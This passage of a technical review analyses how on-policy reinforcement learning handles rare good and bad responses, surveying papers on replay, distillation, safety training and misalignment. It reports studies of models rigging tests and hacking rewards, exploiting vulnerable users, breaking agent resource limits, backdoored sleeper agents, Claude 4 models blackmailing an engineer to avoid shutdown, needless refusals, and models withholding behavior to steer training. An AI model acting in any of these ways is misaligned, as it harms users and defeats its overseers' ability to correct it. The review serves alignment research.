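The gap was much wider with Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less math in pretraining. On five math benchmarks, the warm start followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7%, while the best mixed method averaged 21.5%. This is because the fine-tuned model began reinforcement learning with a training success rate of about 60%, so most of its groups could provide a signal. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps, so the model had to learn to solve the problems while most of its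 own rollouts were still failing.

The corrected results strengthen the case for outside answers, since fine-tuning alone now beats on-policy training on math by several points. They also suggest supplying those answers before reinforcement learning rather than during it. The evidence for LUFFY is weaker than it first appeared, because LUFFY's rerun score is less than a point above what the original paper reported for on-policy training. But Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, and did not test either on a model that already had a good warm start. ReLIFT also needs far fewer outside solutions, which matters if people have to write them.

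### Replaying rare successes

A developer with no stronger model to copy from can save the model's own successes and train on them again. This replay can't produce the first success, but it can help the model learn much more from it than ordinary on-policy training does, which discards each success after one or a few updates.

When every rollout in a group fails, *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier success on the same problem, which restores the contrast that GRPO needs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 47.5% accuracy on AIME 2024 with replay and 35.6% without it. Replaying rare successes may account for only part of this difference, because the method also adds old failures to groups in which every rollout succeeds.

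Replay can also keep a weak model's training from collapsing. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems it mostly failed. On-policy training collapsed, but reusing a few lucky early successes gave the model enough reward to keep learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replay raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 45.3% to 48.3%.

Most of that gain probably didn't come from very rare successes. The method favors problems that the model solves about half the time, and shifting the focus to harder ones lowered performance by about two points. When replay made up three-quarters of each batch instead of half, the model did worse than with on-policy training alone.

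Repeatedly replaying lucky successes can also reinforce faulty reasoning, because some reach the right answer despite it. Zhan and colleagues saw models insert invalid blocks of code into math solutions and traced the habit to such successes. They therefore replay the stored solution with the lowest entropy under the current policy, since correct reasoning tended to have lower entropy. This filter could exclude very rare but sound solutions, because the policy may give unfamiliar solutions high entropy.

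Correct answers can also come from an earlier training run. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected its correct answers and restarted from the original model, adding two of the saved answers to every 16 new rollouts. The second run matched the first run's best AIME 2024 score after 135 steps instead of 380, and eventually reached 39.9%, compared with 38.2% for the first run. The overall saving is smaller than these step counts suggest, because the method also requires the first run. Adding saved failures brought no further benefit, perhaps because a model's mistakes change so much during training that old ones are no longer relevant.

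### What the 2024 preference experiments compared

Research from 2024 seemed to favor on-policy training. It compared offline preference training, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, with online training, which keeps sampling new responses from the current policy.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that online sampling helped most when good responses were unlikely at the start. In one test, the reward favored the shortest possible responses, which the model rarely wrote at first. Training on more recent samples from the model shortened responses faster. When the reward favored responses of average length, using more recent samples made little difference. Methods that lower the probability of rejected responses, such as direct preference optimization, also beat fine-tuning on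 preferred responses alone when good responses were unlikely.

This does not contradict the case for supplying answers. Every slightly shorter response earned a slightly higher reward, so the policy could reach very short ones in small steps, as with partial credit. The coding model has no such steps toward an honest repair that it never attempts. Also, in several of the tests, the starting model wrote the offline responses, so they contained few examples of anything it rarely did.

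Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four tasks, using the same loss for both. Online training gave better responses for the same KL divergence from the starting model. Broader coverage in the online data did not convincingly explain the gap. Offline training improved when the stored responses resembled what the starting model would write. The offline models were better at telling good responses from bad ones, but wrote worse responses themselves.

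These results are a reason to keep training on the model's own mistakes once it can produce some good responses, but they don't show how to obtain the first good response. Newer methods are designed to do both.

### Distillation on the model's own rollouts

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes the rollouts, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for every possible next token at each point. *PAST* (2026) writes the loss as an average over the T tokens of a rollout:

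L = (1/T) Σ KL( q(· | prefix) ‖ π(· | prefix) )

Here q is the teacher's distribution, and the prefix is the prompt plus the student's output so far. The method is on-policy only in that the student generates the prefixes. The teacher may assign high probability to a token that the student would never sample.

This greatly weakens the sampling barrier, because the gradient of this loss pushes each token's logit by q − π, the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. Suppose a single token decides whether a model starts an honest repair, and the teacher chooses the honest token 90% of the time and the student one time in a million. The honest token's logit gets a push of about 0.9, even though the student has never sampled that token.

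The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal. Swapping π and q puts a factor of π back into every push, and the push in the same example shrinks to about 0.000016.

The student still has to reach the points in a rollout where it needs the teacher's advice. Every rollout starts with the prompt, so the teacher can always correct the opening. Once the student starts to follow that advice, its rollouts reach the next step of an honest repair, and the teacher can correct that too. Until then, most of the teacher's advice is about how to continue from a half-finished attempt to rig the tests.

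*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. Both roles see the problem, but only the teacher sees a correct solution. On math benchmarks, this method used tokens more efficiently than reinforcement learning and gave better results than distillation from text the student had not written. It can still learn from a group of rollouts that all fail, because the teacher's probabilities do not depend on any rollout earning a reward.

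The extra information can be something other than a solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists feedback, instructions such as a request to be concise, and answers chosen by majority vote among the model's own attempts. For the coding model, this information could be the specification that forbids test-rigging. Only the teacher would see it, so training would directly teach the student to behave honestly on the ordinary prompt. This should work best if the model can already repair bugs honestly and only needs the instruction to do so. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) takes a similar view of self-distillation in general, and its title calls the teachers "thinking switches."

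Self-distillation also has drawbacks. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that details specific to one problem may not help a student that lacks them at test time, and that the method can suppress checking and self-correction in reasoning models. This suppression probably happens because a teacher that already has the answer has little need to check its work, and the student learns to skip the checks too.

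### What supplied answers cost

A fine-tuned model can learn to imitate solutions without learning skills that carry over to other tasks. In the corrected experiments, the model fine-tuned on math averaged 52.4% on the three other benchmarks, below the 57.3% that the LUFFY paper reported for on-policy training. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, it scored 24.6%, about the same as guessing. Reinforcement learning afterward raised its GPQA score to 40.6% and the average to 59.9%, so the damage was largely reversible. In the LUFFY paper, the average after the same second stage was 44.8%, so the software faults may have made the damage look more lasting than it is.

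The model also copies unintended features of the answers. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models wrote about 5,500 tokens per answer, compared with 2,200 after reinforcement learning, because the DeepSeek-R1 solutions they were trained on were long. But fine-tuning doesn't always narrow what a model can do. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it preserved coverage better than DAPO.

Combining fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one update can be worse than using either alone. When Yan and colleagues added a fine-tuning loss to reinforcement learning, the math average was 40.1%, lower than they got with either fine-tuning or on-policy training alone.

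Adding good answers first requires a person or model that can write them. LUFFY, ReLIFT and the corrected warm starts all used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, with a program to discard those whose final answer was wrong. Programmers could write a few hundred honest repairs for the coding model, but some bugs may be too hard for them. A stronger model could repair those, but it might rig the tests in ways that reviewers miss. Fine-tuning would then teach the rigged repairs as efficiently as the honest ones, because it has no reward that could score them differently.

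## Safety experiments where the safe or the harmful response is rare

Most of the experiments so far rewarded correct answers to math problems. In safety training, the rare response may be a refusal that developers want to teach or a harmful answer that a flawed reward would reinforce. On-policy training has trouble reaching either one, so it is less likely to teach the refusal but also less likely to reinforce the harmful answer.

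### Groups with no safe response

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with plain GRPO and a safe-or-unsafe reward. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe, so every advantage in those groups was zero. On the hardest prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high throughout training while their meanings grew more varied, a pattern the paper calls unsafe diversification.

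Safe responses may still have been within reach even though half the groups contained only unsafe ones. If every prompt were equally hard, a model that answered safely 8.3% of the time would produce all-unsafe groups half the time. The real prompts probably ranged from ones with a fair chance of a safe answer to ones with almost none.

To explain unsafe diversification, Chen and colleagues look at what still acts on a prompt when all eight rewards are equal, namely the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. They assume that every response within the policy's reach is unsafe, and prove that the policy that maximizes these two terms is

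π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^α / Z, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the penalty and the bonus, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Any entropy bonus puts α below 1, which brings the probabilities closer together. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1.0, so α is one half, and the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales. Suppose a model gives three harmful answers to a request, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At the optimum, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the answers are more varied but all still harmful.

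The theorem's result depends on its assumption that the set contains no safe responses. If the set included a refusal with a probability of one in a million, the same formula would raise that probability to about one in 1,350. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an entropy bonus can never lead to a safe response. In practice, the bonus is still unlikely to do so, because it has only a weak effect on very rare tokens and doesn't favor safe ones.

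The size of the bonus may matter too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) used a weight of 0.001 for both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus on most tokens. The optimum depends only on the ratio of the two weights, but larger weights have more influence relative to the reward. Chen and colleagues' ablations vary the parts of their method but not the bonus, so they don't show how much of the diversification the bonus caused.

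### Beacon and its reference answers

Their method, Beacon, keeps GRPO and adds four things:

- A filter sorts the eight rollouts by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest and so on inward, and drops the pair with the smallest gap. In effect, it discards the two middle rollouts.
- For each harmful prompt, supervised training raises the probability of a safe reference answer, including its reasoning.
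- The reward on harmful prompts measures only safety, while the reward on harmless prompts also takes usefulness and honesty into account, so that a needless refusal scores badly.
- A KL penalty on harmless prompts alone keeps the model close to its earlier behavior there.

When every rollout is unsafe, only the second of the four items, off-policy injection, shows the model what to do instead.

For Qwen3-8B, the table gives the share of harmful responses on three benchmarks, the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, and the average of the four, which Chen and colleagues use as the safety error:

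| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 19.57% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 2.2% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 15.52% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 23.2% | 1.9% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 12.49% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.88% |

Human raters put Beacon's error at 1.94%, close to the automatic judge's figure. Four automated methods that search for ways past a model's refusals succeeded 1.3% of the time against Beacon, compared with 11.8% against the GRPO model.

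Chen and colleagues also tried NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO, three general remedies for vanishing advantages. All three had errors between 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. When every response in a group fails, making the update nonzero does not direct it toward a safe response.

Plain GRPO did cut the error on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, from 43.7% to 24.7%, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, from 39.1% to 16.1%, but the trained 8B model refused a quarter of harmless prompts. On Qwen3-4B, the error rose from 22.6% to 24.9%.

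### Testing the explanation

If Beacon works because it supplies the missing safe answer, then removing the reference answers should undo most of the gain. Chen and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Average error | Harmless prompts refused | Safe rollouts on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| Filter and reference answers | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.7% |
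| Everything except the filter | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| Everything except reference answers | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| Full Beacon | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.6% |

Adding reference answers to the filter more than halved the error and doubled the share of safe rollouts, as the explanation predicts. But Beacon without reference answers still cut the error to 4.68%, about four-fifths of the way from GRPO's 15.52% to full Beacon's 1.88%. Its share of safe rollouts was about the same as full Beacon's, so the other components can double that share without supplied answers.

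The filter's effect is harder to explain. It does nothing for an all-unsafe group with equal rewards, and in other groups it only removes the two middle rollouts. Yet the version with only the filter had a third of plain GRPO's error. The GRPO baseline may have differed in some other way, such as its reward.

The ablation's 2.36% average for one version also can't be right as defined, because that version's 14.4% refusal rate on harmless prompts would by itself add 3.6 points to a four-part average. The reference answers probably did reduce harmful responses, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

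### Refusals that an instruction can bring out

Beacon's reference answers come from the training data of an earlier method, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). *ThinkSafe* created this data without an outside teacher. It put a short instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The model then wrote its own reasoning and refusal. A separate safety classifier discarded unsafe responses, and supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give the remaining ones to the original prompt, without the instruction.

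This is close to the removable specification suggested earlier for the coding model, combined with RGPO's step of copying successes onto the original prompt. It works well for refusals, reducing Qwen3-8B's average error from 19.57% to 4.50%. The models could refuse almost perfectly when told to, so the classifier had to discard only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts and 4.84% of those from the smallest Qwen3 model.

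Filtering without the instruction left Qwen3-8B at 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. But this baseline used an unusually strict filter. Lee and colleagues drew five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 10% of the time passes this filter once in 100,000 tries, so the training data contained almost none of the prompts the model needed to improve on. Keeping any prompt with at least one safe response would have retained 41% of such prompts. If the model answered safely only one time in a million, neither rule would help, and the instruction would be essential.

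ThinkSafe helps explain Beacon's result. Fine-tuning on self-written refusals gave an error of 4.50% without reinforcement learning, and Beacon without those refusals reached 4.68% with no supplied answers. Each approach alone achieves most of the reduction in error, and combining them reduces it further. Given these results, the 12.49% error for fine-tuning followed by GRPO is surprisingly high. If the fine-tuning stage used ThinkSafe's data, GRPO undid much of the benefit. If it used other data, the comparison is only weak evidence about warm starts in general.

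A direct comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, which started at 48.2%, favors the instruction in both cost and safety:

| Method | Average error | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 3.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation, with the refusal instruction shown to the teacher | 28.9% | 37.2 |

The self-distillation run used the direction of the KL divergence that barely changes the probability of tokens the student almost never picks. The run's success suggests that the opening words of a refusal were not especially rare before training.

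*Beyond SFT* (2025), by contrast, reports that supervised fine-tuning gave reasoning models unstable safety gains, while reinforcement learning gave consistent ones. The quality of the supplied answers could explain some of the disagreement with results that favor fine-tuning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training Qwen3-8B on answers written by DeepSeek-R1 made it less safe, raising its error to 29.4%. ThinkSafe assumes that earlier training has already taught the model to recognize harm, which may not be true of a base model.

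### Safety training as a buffer

By the same arithmetic, a flawed reward should have trouble corrupting a model that almost never behaves badly.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this by training 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO in three simulated environments. In Therapy Talk, a therapy chatbot talks to people with problems such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, a general assistant talks to people considering taking up something harmful. In Political QA, the model discusses politics. Another language model played the users and rated how satisfied they would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to responses that encouraged a bad habit or flattered their politics. The other half preferred sound advice or balance. A third model scored how exploitative each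 response was, and the main measure was the difference in that score between the two kinds of user.

The models could earn reward without exploiting anyone. They could please gameable users by asking them questions, for example, and several large models earned high ratings in Therapy Talk while encouraging little harm.

In that environment, larger models learned much less exploitation (the rank correlation between size and the exploitation measure was −0.84). To test whether size itself was protective, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models the same way. Chat models of that size showed little or no exploitation, but both base models became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. They conclude that safety training protected the larger chat models by keeping harmful responses out of their rollouts. This is plausible, but chat models differ from base models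 in more than safety training, and two models are a small sample.

In the other two environments, larger models instead became more exploitative, with correlations of +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 in Political QA. The Therapy Talk prompt gives the chatbot the role of a therapist and explicitly states that a user is vulnerable, whereas in Action Advice the model has to infer from the user's tone that they want approval. When the researchers changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk, the positive correlation first disappeared and then approached the negative value found in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to explicit warnings and at picking up subtle cues about what a user wants to hear.

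Eshuijs and colleagues add that off-policy training bypasses the buffer. They trained only with GRPO, so they base this claim on comparisons with other people's work. One earlier study of the same kind of environment sampled 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst. A harmful strategy that appears in just one of those conversations can enter the training set if it earns a high rating, whereas GRPO compares a handful of responses to one prompt.

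### Harm that early samples do not show

Exploitation at the start of training poorly predicted exploitation at the end. In Therapy Talk, the Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no measurable exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for about half of training, then quickly became exploitative and ended up worse than the two smallest models. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models remained much safer.

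Eshuijs and colleagues drew 100 responses from each untrained model to test whether exploitation in these samples predicted the outcome of training. It did not do so significantly in any environment. They also measured how improbable harmful responses were under each model compared with safe ones, but this did not predict the outcome either.

The failure of the first test is not surprising, because a hundred harmless responses in a row are compatible with a harmful rate of 3%. Each run covered about 300 prompts from gameable users with five rollouts each, so at that rate around 42 groups would contain a harmful response. That is plenty for training to amplify, so the 4-billion-parameter model may already have produced harmful responses occasionally before training.

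*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) reports similar cases with agents. In one task, Qwen3.5-4B had to complete computing jobs within a limit on outside requests, which the prompt stated. It could always finish the basic job within the limit, but breaking the limit got more work done and earned more reward. After GRPO training on the reward alone, the share of attempts that broke the limit for extra reward rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. The model also learned such violations on nine cases where it had committed none in 36 recorded attempts.

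Shen's nine cases are weaker evidence than they may appear. A model that breaks the rule 20% of the time would show no violations in four attempts 41% of the time, and picking out the clean cases afterward favors these chance results. The violations may also have spread from other tasks, since all the tasks share the same weights. Either way, a developer who had looked only at those samples would have been wrongly reassured.

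The profitable shortcut doesn't have to be common in the training data either. When breaking the limit was profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks, the rate of profitable violations on restricted tasks still reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

### Rewarding bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful behavior makes a model malicious on unrelated questions. They trained two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, one with ordinary safety training and one "helpful-only" version without it. Their grader gave high scores to insecure code or to wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance.

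Both the safety-trained and helpful-only versions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, the helpful-only one substantially more often. Supervised fine-tuning on bad answers produced no such difference between the safety-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training because it generates its own training data.

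The sampling barrier would predict this contrast, although the two experiments differed in both models and methods. Safety training limited how far the damage spread, but it did not stop the o3-mini models from learning to give bad advice, since nearly all of them eventually earned close to the maximum reward. One possible reason the damage spread less is that a helpful-only model more often gives bad advice with open malice, and training then reinforces the malice along with the error. A safety-trained model may find ways to be wrong without malice.

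### The same barrier in both directions

An aligned model that produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries has a 14% chance of producing one in 1,500 rollouts, roughly the number each model in the 11-model study wrote for gameable users. In a million rollouts, it would produce about 100. The buffer in Therapy Talk therefore comes from short runs, and longer training under the same flawed reward could weaken it. The same numbers apply to a misaligned model whose honest responses are equally rare, so short training would leave it almost unchanged, while longer training might correct it.

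Rare safe responses get more outside help than rare harmful ones. A developer who wants safe responses can write them, or draw them out with an instruction, as Lee and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Nobody supplies harmful responses in this way unless they are poisoning the data. The barrier is therefore easier to overcome for safe responses, provided developers know that something is wrong and can say what a good response looks like.

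On-policy reinforcement learning can fail to reinforce harmful responses because the policy rarely samples them. This protection requires no extra work, but it depends on the rate of harmful responses, which is too low to measure with a few hundred samples, and the reward may favor harmful behavior in every batch.

Shen tried to reverse learned misbehavior with rewards alone. Subtracting 1 from the reward for any violation worked well when training started from the original model. Profitable violations fell to zero, and the share of tasks completed without any violation rose from 72.9% to 91.7%. In separate runs, the benefit partly carried over to a kind of task left out of training, where profitable violations were 27.4% with the penalty and 45.2% without it. When training started from a model that had already learned to break the rules, the same penalty removed only part of the problem.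 This is probably not because good behavior was too rare. A policy that breaks the rules 70% of the time still produces both good and bad responses in 94% of groups of eight, so training could usually compare the two.

The main gap in this evidence is that no experiment here began with a model that misbehaved on almost every attempt. All of these models behaved well fairly often before anyone tried to correct them, and Qwen3-8B already gave safe responses to most of the test prompts.

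### Refusals and subtler kinds of good behavior

A refusal is among the easiest safe responses to teach. It can be a single sentence, it needs no skill, and its first few words largely determine the rest. Chat models have also seen many refusals in earlier training. An honest repair from the coding model is harder to teach because it is longer, it has to work, and no standard opening guarantees it.

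Models can also learn to refuse without learning which prompts to refuse. One method in Lee and colleagues' comparison trained Qwen3-8B on refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, and the model then refused 37.6% of harmless prompts. *DeShortcut-Align* attributes part of the problem to safety training, both supervised and reinforcement-based, which can tie safe behavior to superficial cues such as particular wording or formatting. The behavior then breaks down when the prompt template changes.

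Safety-trained models also perform worse when the harm is less obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both responded safely to every direct harmful request. When they had to piece the harmful goal together from fragments, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

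Kim and Kumar wanted a model to think through the harmful reading of a request and still answer safely, which should help it tell dangerous requests from innocent ones that merely sound dangerous. Four open models rarely did this on 1,000 harmful prompts. Their reasoning mostly stayed safe throughout, and when it turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

When Kim and Kumar rewarded the combination over the whole response, the reasoning became more harmful than the task required, harmful reasoning spread to ordinary requests, and the answers to those requests got worse. Training worked once they scored the reasoning and the answer separately and applied each score only to its own part of the text. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model then had the best balance of safety and helpfulness among open models of its class and size. However, they had chosen a starting model whose earlier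 fine-tuning had already made its reasoning more exploratory.

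## Misbehavior in situations that training does not visit

The remedies discussed so far, including hints, partial credit and supplied answers, all apply to prompts that training already includes. If a model misbehaves only in situations that those prompts leave out, its training rollouts contain no bad response to penalize, and its developers may not know that anything needs correcting.

### Full reward and no correction

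Suppose developers train the coding model on 10,000 bugs, and every prompt mentions that an engineer will review the change. The model repairs each bug honestly in all eight rollouts, so all 80,000 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero. But when a prompt says that nobody will review the change, the model rigs the tests 90% of the time. If one request in 50 says this after release, a million requests will produce about 18,000 rigged repairs.

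A model that repaired bugs honestly everywhere would receive exactly the same 80,000 rewards. The training objective averages only over the training prompts, so both models are optimal and the gradient does not favor either one. Larger groups, a higher temperature or worked solutions to the same bugs would not change this. In a real run, some repairs would fail and cause updates. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, those updates could also change how it behaves when there is no reviewer, but the reward would not control the direction of that change.

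ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* gives a simpler example from a video game. During training, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always on the right side of the screen, so it may learn to move right rather than look for the coin. When the coin is later on the left, the agent misses it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

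Adding the missing situation to training can restore the signal quickly. Suppose the developers add 100 prompts without a reviewer, and the model repairs those bugs honestly 10% of the time. About 57 of the 100 groups will contain both honest and rigged repairs. If the model is almost never honest without a reviewer, the developers will also need hints or supplied answers.

### Misbehavior that outlasted safety training

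In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues note in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that this behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Because Hubinger and colleagues had planted the triggers, their study left open whether ordinary training could produce similar behavior.

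Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) suggests that misbehavior can persist in situations that training does not visit. Models that learned to exploit flawed rewards in the company's own training environments also became misaligned on other tests. Anthropic then gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task.

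Eshuijs and colleagues list more varied safety training among the measures that worked in Anthropic's study. Another was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it does not learn to associate exploiting rewards with being malicious. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, but it did not prevent the problem when the researchers added the prompt to stored episodes afterward and fine-tuned the model on them.

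*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a follow-up study, tested whether developers could instead teach models the same idea before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. The models seemed to accept this, but they still became significantly more misaligned as they learned to exploit rewards. They ended up more misaligned than both models that received the message in their prompts and similar models trained in an environment designed to resist exploits.

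Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that standard tests miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with safe recipes for other food. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" safely every time, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a fishing trip.

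Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 such examples, only 0.41% of answers with the Python instruction were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Each condition had 2,400 answers, so the counts were roughly ten misaligned answers with the instruction and one without. The chat training seems to have removed most of the misalignment in the coding format too, even though it did not use that format. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how large the remaining gap would be after on-policy reinforcement learning.

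### Broadening the training at Anthropic

Anthropic has since described a similar gap in the training of its Claude 4 models, some of which blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that nearly all the reinforcement learning environments for teaching harmlessness were chats without tools. They concluded that this missing coverage was the main cause of the bad behavior, after considering whether some part of training had rewarded it. In situations unlike its safety training, the model seemed to revert to behavior learned from pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

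They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested it on scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | About 3% |
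| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final revision step | Not stated | 19% |

To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction while the model wrote its responses and removed it before training, much as ThinkSafe did with refusals. The advice data worked just as well with far less text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader automated assessment. Training on the same topic without the last step, in which Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, left the misalignment rate almost as high as with no training.

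Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test lowered the test score without lowering misalignment on other automated audits. Developers who train this way could therefore miss misalignment that the test would otherwise have revealed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in situations far from those scenarios much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

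Most of these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, but one tested prompt coverage in reinforcement learning. The researchers took existing chat environments, left the users' harmful requests unchanged, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. Although the model never needed the tools, its behavior in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios improved faster than with the original environments, by a small but significant margin.

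Documents also helped here. Training on texts about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. The apparent conflict with *Shallow Beliefs* may come from a difference in rewards. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded harmless behavior, whereas the models in *Shallow Beliefs* could earn reward by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

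### When a correction carries over

Adding unused tools to some safety prompts probably helped because the absence of tools then no longer predicted when good behavior would be rewarded. When every safety prompt is a plain chat, a model earns the same reward whether it learns to behave well in all settings or only in plain chats.

Models learn such accidental rules. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble training data from separate datasets, each with its own style and purpose, so the style of a prompt can come to trigger a behavior. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers also traced many failures in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to patterns in its supervised data. These patterns had survived the later reinforcement learning.

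A correction also carries over better when the new situation calls for the same habit. Shen trained one model with a penalty for breaking resource limits and another on task reward alone, then gave both 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules for releasing a piece of work changed partway through. For example, a report might pass validation before the owner revised the validation rule, making the report outdated. Both models completed all the work, but the model trained with the penalty did so without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the other. Respecting a resource limit and renewing an outdated report both require checking what the current rules allow.

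Training on task reward alone had taught the comparison model to break limits, so part of that difference may come from the penalty preventing this. The transfer was also incomplete. When receiving an approval created new obligations, the model trained with the penalty finished safely in only 62.5% of attempts, though this was still far above the other model's 27.1%.

If the coding model has learned to use the mention of a reviewer as a cue, varying the prompts would make that cue less useful only if the developers thought to vary whether a reviewer is mentioned.

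### Searching for prompts that bring out failures

Automated searches can find situations that developers did not think of. Murray and colleagues' tool, SURF, starts from a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request. It combines up to five prompt features, such as a topic or a type of phrasing, and has a language model write a prompt that fits them. Another model scores the tested model's response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. SURF repeats this process, typically with 360 new prompts per round, and chooses features from high-scoring prompts more often.

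SURF found failures in every model tested. For four of the seven models, all 75 of the final prompts in the search for needless refusals produced one, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often users would see a refusal. The failures were repeatable. When the researchers reworded the best prompts and sampled 100 responses to each version, failure rates generally stayed in the tens of percent.

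Searching for failures in agents takes more manual work. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated deployments, ran models in them with an automated auditor and read the transcripts. They then ran selected scenarios 20 times per model. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail up to 14% of the time in that scenario. It might also fail more often in a slightly different scenario, because the researchers had refined their scenarios against particular models.

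This kind of search gives developers new training prompts, but only for failures that someone has thought to describe or can recognize in a transcript. Researchers have found that models can learn to withhold a behavior during reinforcement learning. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that a sufficiently aware model could steer its own training by controlling what it explores.

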